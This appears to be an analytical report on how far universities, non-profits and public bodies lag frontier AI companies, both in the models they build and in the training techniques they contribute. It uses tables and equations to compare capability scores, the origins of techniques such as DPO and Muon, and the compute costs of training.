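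Falcon-180B, released in September 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research institute in the United Arab Emirates, allows a direct comparison between a public body and the frontier. It scores 111.4, while GPT-4, released six months earlier, scores 125.8. Falcon's uncertainty range is wide, from 108 to 124, but even its upper end is below GPT-4's central score. Training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 and almost five times as much as Meta used for Llama 2-70B. Llama 2 nevertheless scores slightly higher, at 113.2. A large amount of computing power evidently wasn't enough by itself, though the difference between Falcon's and Llama 2's scores is well within the uncertainty.

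Three more recent candidates, all from 2025, are Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Think and Olmo 3.1 32B Think and the Swiss public consortium's Apertus 70B Instruct. They have the top scores in Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. The index rates how much developers disclose, so it helps identify strong non-commercial models but doesn't rank their abilities. Olmo 3.1 32B Think is probably among the most capable non-commercial models.

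Ai2 (2025) reports that its Olmo 2 32B, released in March 2025, was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has an ECI score of 118, and GPT-4o mini was a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o, which scores 128.8, so Olmo 2 32B would probably score between 118 and 129. OpenAI's models reached the lower part of that range with GPT-4 in March 2023 and the top with GPT-4o in May 2024, which puts Olmo 2 32B roughly ten months to two years behind.

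Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 32B Think as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. That is a remarkable result for a non-profit, but "comparable" is generous. In Stanford HAI's chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American school students, Olmo 3 gets 78.1% and the other models get between 91.3% and 95.7%, so it makes at least two and a half times as many mistakes as any of them. Contest mathematics also tends to overstate the ability of small models with good post-training, so the gap in general ability may be larger.

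A reasonable guess for Olmo 3.1's ECI score is about 138, the midpoint between GPT-4o (128.8) and Grok 4 (147.1). OpenAI's o1-mini led the index in September 2024 with a similar score, 136.6 in Epoch AI's data. On this guess, the best Ai2 model at the end of 2025 was about 15 months behind the frontier. The gap would be about 19 months if Olmo 3.1 only matched GPT-4o, and about a year if it matched o1 (142.7).

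| Outside model | Release | ECI score | Leading model at the time | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 111.4 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 14 |
| Olmo 2 32B | March 2025 | 118–129 (estimate) | o1, 142.7 | 14–25 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | about 138 (guess) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | about 17 |

These gaps are much larger than the ones people usually quote for open models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. But that figure depends on models from companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. For models from non-commercial actors, a year or more is a better estimate, though it is based on only a handful of models.

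### What a count leaves out

Stanford HAI's chart counts each notable model once, whatever its importance, so its totals are a poor measure of how much each organization has advanced the frontier. For 2014 to 2025, it gives Ai2 12 models, almost as many as Anthropic's 13, and gives Stanford University and Tsinghua University 26 each, twice Anthropic's total.

A model's affiliation shows who trained it, not who invented its methods. Meta's Llama 3 counts as entirely industry work, though its developers used academic techniques such as byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention. Likewise, a model that a university trained with Google's methods would count as academic work. It is often impossible to check whose methods a newer model uses, because the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 didn't release the training code.

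## How many of the ideas inside leading models came from outside companies?

Outsiders have supplied a larger share of the ideas behind leading models than of the models themselves. Working without a company, they built about 3% of the notable models of 2025, whereas academics developed 7 of the 36 pre-training techniques (19%) that Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The academic share is lower among recent techniques, and lower still when techniques are weighted by how much compute they save.

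### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the leading open-weight models of their day and their developers had described the training in detail. The catalogue also covers three earlier models that these two build on. A technique qualified if the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. For each technique, Barnett found the original paper, estimated the compute used in its experiments and labelled it as academic or industry work. Barnett doesn't total the labels, so the 19% comes from counting them.

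The academic entries are byte-pair encoding, AdamW, RMSNorm, FlashAttention, context parallelism, warp specialisation and annealing on high-quality data. Warp specialisation gives groups of threads on a chip different jobs, so some fetch data while others calculate. Annealing here means saving the best text for the end of pre-training, when the adjustments to the weights get smaller.

Academics contributed two of the four techniques for preparing data and text, and two of the seven that make each training step more efficient. They contributed only one of the eight changes to model architecture and one of the nine methods for spreading training across many chips. Groups without a large cluster have little reason to work on such methods and no way to test them.

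Academics write most of the papers on large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers to academic institutions, 1,425 to industry and 239 to others, which gives academia about three-quarters. But many papers test, explain or apply models instead of proposing new ways to train them, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how much outsiders influence leading models.

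### Three techniques from universities

Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters. A program finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges it into one new symbol, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single symbols, while rare words are split into more common pieces. Earlier translation systems had a fixed list of words and couldn't handle any others. The programmer Philip Gage had published the procedure in 1994 as a way to compress files, and the Edinburgh researchers saw that it would solve the vocabulary problem.

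RMSNorm, also from Edinburgh, keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control as they pass through dozens of layers. An earlier method, LayerNorm, takes the n values in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides each value by √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n), then multiplies the result by a learned factor. This takes less arithmetic than LayerNorm and works about as well.

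AdamW, from the University of Freiburg, is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight after each batch of examples. Its predecessor Adam keeps a running average m of a weight's gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in error) and a running average v of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, so that weights with large gradients don't take huge steps. Developers also like to shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is known as weight decay. They used to do this by adding a term λw to the gradient, where w is the weight and λ is a small constant. But Adam then divided that term by √v as well, so the weights with the largest gradients shrank the least. AdamW applies the shrinking separately:

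w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here η is the step size. Barnett estimates that the experiments took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine with eight H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, would finish them in about an hour and a half.

### How firm is the 19%?

Developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Five of the techniques come from DeepSeek itself, and four of those in Llama 3 come from Meta. Removing them raises the academic share, as the table shows. All the figures are calculated from Barnett's list.

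| Way of counting | Academic techniques | All techniques | Academic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barnett's labels | 7 | 36 | 19% |
| Without DeepSeek's own five | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| Without Meta's four as well | 7 | 27 | 26% |
| LLM.int8() counted as academic | 8 | 36 | 22% |
| Techniques used in both models counted twice | 9 | 41 | 22% |
| Published by the end of 2019 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Published since 2020 | 3 | 26 | 12% |

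LLM.int8() is a way to run a model with most of its numbers stored in 8 bits. Barnett labels it industry work. Its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, but he did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook's AI lab, so the label is defensible. Barnett credits the annealing entry to academia, which is also debatable because the large team behind it included people at Apple and Toyota's research institute.

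The catalogue also seems to have missed at least one outside contribution. To help DeepSeek-V3 handle long documents, DeepSeek used YaRN, a method from EleutherAI and Nous Research, which began as a volunteer group and became a start-up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes YaRN as a way to adapt a model trained mostly on short texts with little further training on long ones. DeepSeek applied it after the main training run, which may be why a list of pre-training techniques leaves it out.

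The date of a technique matters more than these corrections. Academics produced 4 of the 10 techniques from before 2020 but only 3 of the 26 since. DeepSeek's self-citation doesn't explain the fall, because without its five techniques the recent share is 3 of 21 (14%). The numbers are small, and counting two more of the 26 recent techniques as academic would raise the share to 19%. But the fall fits the decline in academic models over the same period.

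### Whose ideas companies adopt

*Who is leading in AI* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies with one another. It recorded which of 26 techniques were used in each of the ten largest language models with public documentation in June 2023, including Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. Google had contributed 14 of the techniques, which were used 55 times across the ten models. OpenAI had contributed 5, used 19 times, and Meta 3, used 13 times. On average, a technique from any of these companies appeared in about four of the models.

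This study can't show what share of ideas came from outside companies, because Cottier and colleagues left out techniques whose authors were all academics, such as Adam. They also credited joint work to companies. For example, they list LayerNorm under Google, though two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both. They dropped weight decay because they could trace it to a 1943 paper by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Academic ideas that old are so widespread that nobody gets credit for them in a catalogue of recent innovations.

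### Weighing ideas by the compute they save

A count of techniques gives RMSNorm the same weight as the Transformer, the architecture that almost every language model now uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) instead measures how much compute individual techniques save. If a new method matches an old one's performance using C/f operations instead of C, its compute-equivalent gain is f.

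The researchers began with a small Transformer and changed one part at a time. Most changes, including those to the optimiser and normalisation method (the categories that include AdamW and RMSNorm), made less than a twofold difference to compute efficiency. The gains also overlapped, so the tested changes and the Transformer itself together improved compute efficiency 7.9-fold over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

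That older design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The exponent α, which sets how fast the rest of the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly in proportion to C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute C. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

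A Transformer with the older versions of four components had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089. The smaller improvements since 2017 therefore seem to save about the same fraction of compute at every size.

The other change whose value grows with scale is a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 OpenAI published scaling rules that favoured larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models, and the older one is much less efficient only in big runs.

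Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's scaling rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on their logarithms. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, corrected the scaling rule. Companies therefore get at least 88% of the credit on this measure. Most of the remaining 12% is for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, and Google researchers did much to develop that too. The academic share is probably a few per cent.

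The size of the total gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the study for extending its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than large LSTMs. The ranking is more reliable than the total, because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain in all the tests that Gundlach and colleagues ran.

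When an idea's gains grow with compute, outsiders are at a disadvantage. A university with a small budget benefits less from the idea than a company does, and may not recognise its value because the gain looks modest in a small test. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 FLOP, or roughly a year on a machine with eight H100s. However, a shortage of hardware doesn't explain why no university invented the Transformer. Barnett estimates that the Transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or a few hours on the same machine, and Google's researchers ran them on eight older chips.

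### The academic work behind the company breakthroughs

The Transformer depends on attention, which a group centered at the University of Montreal introduced for translation in 2014. Translation networks at the time had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. The Montreal group let the network look back at every word of the original and learn how much weight to give each one. In 2017, Google removed the part that read the words in sequence and relied on attention alone, which let a chip process all the positions in a training text at once.

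Scaling rules came from both companies and universities. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that error falls predictably as training data grows. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT (later a co-author of Gundlach's study) and colleagues published formulas that covered both data and model size. OpenAI published its rules a few months later, and their first author, Jared Kaplan, was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University while working with OpenAI.

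The result depends heavily on how much credit these predecessors get. If the Montreal group got half the credit for the Transformer, for instance, the academic share of the compute savings would rise from a few per cent to about 40%. No experiment can settle the right split. Half seems generous, since attention had been public for almost three years and building a whole network from it took further insight. But without the earlier work, the Transformer would probably have come later.

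The starting point also affects how much credit universities get. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress from the LSTM, which two academics, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, published in 1997. The LSTM itself gets no credit because it is the baseline. Universities would get much more credit in a study that measured progress from 1990.

### Savings in time and better data

Gundlach's measure counts only savings in operations, which leaves out other improvements to training. FlashAttention saves time but not operations, so it would score zero. RMSNorm scores low for similar reasons, since part of its value is that training runs fail less often.

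Data may matter more than architecture or optimisers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Here too the gains overlapped, because the yearly rate they report for both together implies a total reduction of about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the two would give 44-fold.

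Outsiders did much of the work on public data. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive, and EleutherAI made another, the Pile. Barnett's annealing entry comes from a mostly academic project to find better training data. The project's researchers reported a tenfold efficiency gain from their collection, while Gundlach and colleagues assume at most a threefold gain from better data.

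The experiment probably overstates how much filtering helps a frontier model. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text than large models, which can learn from almost anything useful. The test also favoured some kinds of data. The Pile scored worse than a 2019 collection of web pages, perhaps because code, patents and legal opinions don't help much with simple multiple-choice questions. Companies also now buy or generate a lot of private data, which no public experiment covers.

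### Direct preference optimisation

Barnett left out post-training, where a university made one of the best-known contributions of recent years. The established method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The procedure is expensive and often unstable.

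In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Mathematically, the ideal result of the old procedure is a model π that gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

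The constant is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so it disappears when comparing two of them. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, by minimising

−log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

where people preferred answer a to answer b, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In effect, the training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The Stanford group called this direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

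Meta used DPO for Llama 3, one of the two models in Barnett's catalogue, so a list that included post-training would have at least one more academic entry. It would also have more company entries, such as the reinforcement learning that DPO replaced.

DPO's importance at the frontier has probably fallen since then. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas newer reasoning models improve by making many fresh attempts at problems and getting rewards for the successful ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such process. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, using its own reinforcement-learning method, GRPO. It then trains a single model to imitate the specialists on text the single model generates. For this last step DeepSeek cites a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University and Microsoft, as well as work by a start-up, so outsiders still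 play some part.

### Muon

The optimiser Muon is the clearest recent case of an idea that began outside the large companies and reached leading models. Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, introduced it in late 2024 with six co-authors, including two at MIT. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that training with it matches AdamW's results using substantially less data and adds less than 3% to running time.

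Muon updates a whole matrix of weights as a unit, whereas AdamW treats each weight separately. Muon takes the running average of the matrix's gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions of change and Σ holds their strengths. A few strong directions usually dominate, so Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction roughly the same strength and lets the model also learn from the weaker ones. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

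Much of the early testing happened in a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. The contest fits Benkler's conditions for peer production well because each attempt is short and independent, and anyone with the right machine can check the result. Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Jordan and colleagues also matched the largest version of GPT-2 with $175 of computing.

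The Chinese company Moonshot then made Muon suitable for large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added AdamW's weight decay and adjusted the update sizes, then trained a model with 3 billion active parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text). That run took about 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $140,000, or 800 times as much as the GPT-2 run. Barnett's estimates leave out most follow-up work of this kind, so they understate what it takes to turn an idea into something a company will trust.

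Moonshot used a further modified version of Muon for Kimi K2 in 2025. In 2026 DeepSeek adopted Muon for most parts of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version took about 10^25 FLOP to train by the same estimate. Muon is one of the three main upgrades DeepSeek lists for the model, and the other two are largely DeepSeek's own work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from a variant of Muon that treats each attention head separately, and cites similar findings from Z.ai's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

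*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW in training runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon's advantage grew when the models processed more examples between updates, as they do when developers spread training over many chips. The companies with the largest clusters may therefore gain the most from an idea that came from cheap experiments. Jordan joined OpenAI soon after publishing Muon.

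### Ideas are getting more expensive

Six of the seven academic techniques in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10^21 FLOP, which a machine with eight H100s could do in about four days. The seventh, annealing, is the most recent and took 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 15 months on that machine. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the median company technique took about 27 times as much as the median academic one, partly because the company techniques are newer.

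Barnett finds that the compute used to develop a new technique has grown by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% range from 1.86 to 3.38. Chip performance per dollar has grown by only about 1.3 times a year, so the computing cost of a typical new technique has roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median new technique will require 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would take the eight-chip machine ten years.

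This trend describes typical techniques, and Muon came from much smaller experiments than it would suggest. The trend also leaves out the quarter of the catalogue that needed almost no computation. Those techniques do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a model. But most are designed for large clusters, so testing one may take thousands of chips for a short time.

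### What company secrecy hides

All of these counts rely on what companies publish. Barnett could study only open-weight models, and Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little about them was public. Frontier companies have a strong incentive to keep their best methods secret. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its compute. Amodei described many gains of about 1.2-fold, some of about twofold and an occasional one of about tenfold.

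Byrnes doubts that these gains are as large as Amodei suggests. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than tenfold. He also suspects that Amodei counts some hardware progress twice. Still, even a modest number of secret techniques would lower the outside share. If companies had one unpublished technique for each of the 29 industry techniques in Barnett's catalogue, the academic share would fall from 19% to 11%.

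Secrecy can also give outsiders credit for being first when they were only the first to publish. In November 2024 Ai2 described a method it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, and said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but gave few details. A catalogue based on publications might credit Ai2 with an idea that OpenAI was already using.

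On balance, published counts probably overstate the outside share of the ideas in the very best models, because a company can keep its own ideas hidden for years, while academic ideas are usually public from the start. Some errors have the opposite effect, since closed models almost certainly contain academic techniques that their developers never mention, and companies that do publish tend to cite their own staff.

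## What can universities, non-profits and public bodies afford to train?

A cheap experiment can produce a good idea, but using it to build a leading model takes a large training run. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate that 80–90% of a model's performance at the frontier comes from training compute rather than technique. If that is roughly right, what outsiders can build depends mainly on how much hardware they can buy, rent or borrow.

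### Compute against technique

Mertens and colleagues gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Each model had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They estimated training compute from each model's parameters and training tokens in the usual way, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + ε

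Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures techniques that had spread through the whole field by a given date. The developer term captures whatever lets one company get more from the same compute than others do, the "secret sauce" of the title. The last term, ε, is the remainder specific to each model.

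The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first year of the data (30.2%), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best in the last period (84.6%). The equation breaks down the gain from the first score to the second as follows, with rounded figures.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
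| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Techniques shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's advantage over Meta | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The extra compute alone would have been enough for the whole gain. The negative entry means GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's. The 80–90% figure comes from a similar split of each model's score, in which the share due to compute rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5.

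Technique matters much more for models below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score, while features of individual models explain 47%. Among the ten main companies in the data, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. Companies' own methods and shared methods contributed about equally to that fall.

Small developers, many of them non-profits, also seem to get less capability from each computing operation. All ten companies were estimated to be more efficient than the small developers, from DeepSeek at 2.3 times their efficiency to Microsoft at 60 times. For several companies, including DeepSeek and OpenAI, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Microsoft's estimate is more precise but overstates its efficiency, because Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by stronger models, and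 the calculation leaves out the computation used to make those stronger models.

The 50-fold fall has a similar weakness. The efficient model at the end of the comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained on another 94 billion tokens. The study's compute figure, about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, matches that further training alone. Training the larger model took nearly 300 times as much compute. The result is therefore encouraging for outsiders who can start from somebody else's model, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could train from scratch.

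### How far to trust the 80–90%

The frontier result depends on a few closed models whose makers don't publish their training compute. Mertens and colleagues took estimates from an outside website, LifeArchitect.ai, and these look high, with GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if the true figure were ten times lower, a β of 0.79 would still attribute about 2.1 of the 2.5 points to compute. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models from that website, and compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

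Most of the 809 models are adaptations of about 200 base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. MMLU-Pro is also only one test. On hard mathematics problems, compute explains a little less of the best models' performance (73–75%), and the efficiency gap between a company's better and worse models is 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

A bigger problem is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning and have led the field since the period its data covers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show how much can change after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5, the top model in the regression, had a better pre-training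 result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149.

When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to the data, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. It is probably safer to read their result as showing that scale accounts for most frontier progress than that it accounts for 80–90%. Outsiders would still need a lot of hardware for reinforcement learning.

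### The price of 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. This figure covers both pre-training and post-training, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replies in the thread that the Fable and Mythos models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most", and guesses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5. 10^26 FLOP is therefore a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to train a model close to the frontier in 2026, though it may be too low for the best model.

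An H100 chip can usefully perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, or 40% of its peak. The sum is then simple:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by spring 2026, and Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* puts the new price at $2.35 an hour.

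Listed prices for short rentals vary widely. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (updated in November), found that most were between $2 and $7 and cited a median near $3.39. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a November median of $1.60, but for a group of chips that includes several older or weaker than the H100.

| Price per chip-hour | Basis | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
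| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.60 | Sarı's median for a mixed group of chips | $111 million |
| $2.00 | Round figure | $139 million |
| $2.35 | Rallies, spring 2026 | $163 million |
| $3.39 | Median cited by Narahari | $235 million |

Nobody would pay list price for 70 million chip-hours, so $2.35 per chip-hour is probably the most useful of these prices. At that rate, the run costs about $160 million. Newer chips would lower the cost, if a buyer can get them, because they do more work per dollar.

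The 40% utilisation is optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training at two Chinese companies, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating text. If half of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, the run would need about 175 million chip-hours and cost about $410 million at the same rent. Two runs with the same number of operations can therefore differ in price by more than a factor of two, which matters to an outsider who budgets from published operation counts.

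### Experiments, people and mistakes

The final training run is the smaller part of the compute bill. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth of it going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs took 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller companies that disclose their spending in stock-market filings.

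If a $160 million run made up the same share of an outsider's budget, the whole research programme would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.7 billion. This estimate is rough because the percentages describe a year's work on several models. A follower should also be able to skip many experiments by learning from the leaders' published work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

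Non-profits don't seem to avoid the cost of experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take 82% of a training effort, a share well within the range for companies. Ai2 publishes its experiments so that other outsiders can avoid repeating them, which saves money for the group as a whole but not for the organisation that pays for them first.

It is also hard to save compute by inventing better methods. Epoch AI points out that a lab often needs plenty of compute to find out whether a method still works at scale. Labs with little compute still have good reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has invented several.

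Salaries add to these costs. Ai2 has roughly 200 staff, who would cost $50 million a year at an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads. Leading companies offer their best researchers many times $250,000. Developers also pay for data licences, experts to write and grade training examples, storage, and training runs that fail partway through.

### What Ai2 and the Swiss can pay for

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for scientific research. Nvidia is contributing $77 million, so slightly less than half of the funding is public. Ai2 brought the first computers online in May 2026, which use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

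At $2.35 per H100-hour, Ai2's entire five-year award would buy about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is slightly less than one 10^26 FLOP training run needs, and would leave nothing for staff or experiments. Spread evenly, the award comes to $30 million a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of Ai2's five-year award in a little over a day.

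Z.ai and MiniMax are more useful comparisons than OpenAI, which is an extreme case. In the year or so before their stock-market listings, Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute and MiniMax spent $141 million, about seven and five times Ai2's yearly share of the award. Z.ai's models are among the best with open weights. A government could match that spending fairly easily, and so could a few very rich donors.

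Training runs outside commercial labs have been much smaller than 10^26 FLOP. Ai2 reported in its technical report that training Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which costs $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier experiments. That is still strikingly low for a model that was perhaps 15 months behind the frontier at the end of 2025.

Apertus, a larger effort, was built by Switzerland's federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. The main version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers estimate that the run takes about 90 days on 4,096 of the chips in Alps, the national supercomputer. Renting that many H100-class chips for 90 days would cost about $21 million.

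By these figures, each chip in the Apertus run did about 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second, half the rate in the worked example. Alps is a good machine, but its operators built it for many kinds of science, and the team had to solve problems that a company with a dedicated training cluster would have faced years earlier. At the Apertus rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost twice as much as in the worked example.

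The regression suggests that if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scored 85% on a test like MMLU-Pro, a model with the same techniques but Apertus's compute, about one-sixteenth as much, would score about 69%. The real gap is probably wider because companies also tend to have better techniques, especially in post-training.

### Public supercomputers

Governments own computers that could, in theory, train a near-frontier model. The table shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 FLOP if it ran no other jobs and every chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

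| Machine | AI chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 17 months |
| Alps, Lugano | about 10,800 | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 | 4 months |

All of these times would double at the speed of the Apertus run. JUPITER, which opened in 2025 and cost about €500 million, is the only one of the three machines that could finish before the result was badly out of date. Training would occupy the whole machine for four to eight months, leaving no time for other users. Climate scientists, chemists and physicists also use these machines, and the Swiss weather service runs its forecasts on Alps.

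Public programmes therefore give each project much less computing time. In 2024 the European Commission divided 8 million chip-hours on two supercomputers among the four winners of a contest for developers of large models. The average award was 2 million hours, about 3% of the H100-hours a 10^26 run needs, and the chips were slower than H100s. All four winners were companies, so public spending on computers doesn't necessarily produce non-commercial models.

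The American programme has been smaller than its designers wanted. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, with a budget of $2.6 billion over six years to serve researchers across the country. A year later the NSF started a pilot instead, which relied partly on gifts from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. This access suits the many academics who want to test an idea or study an existing model, but no single project gets enough for a large training run.

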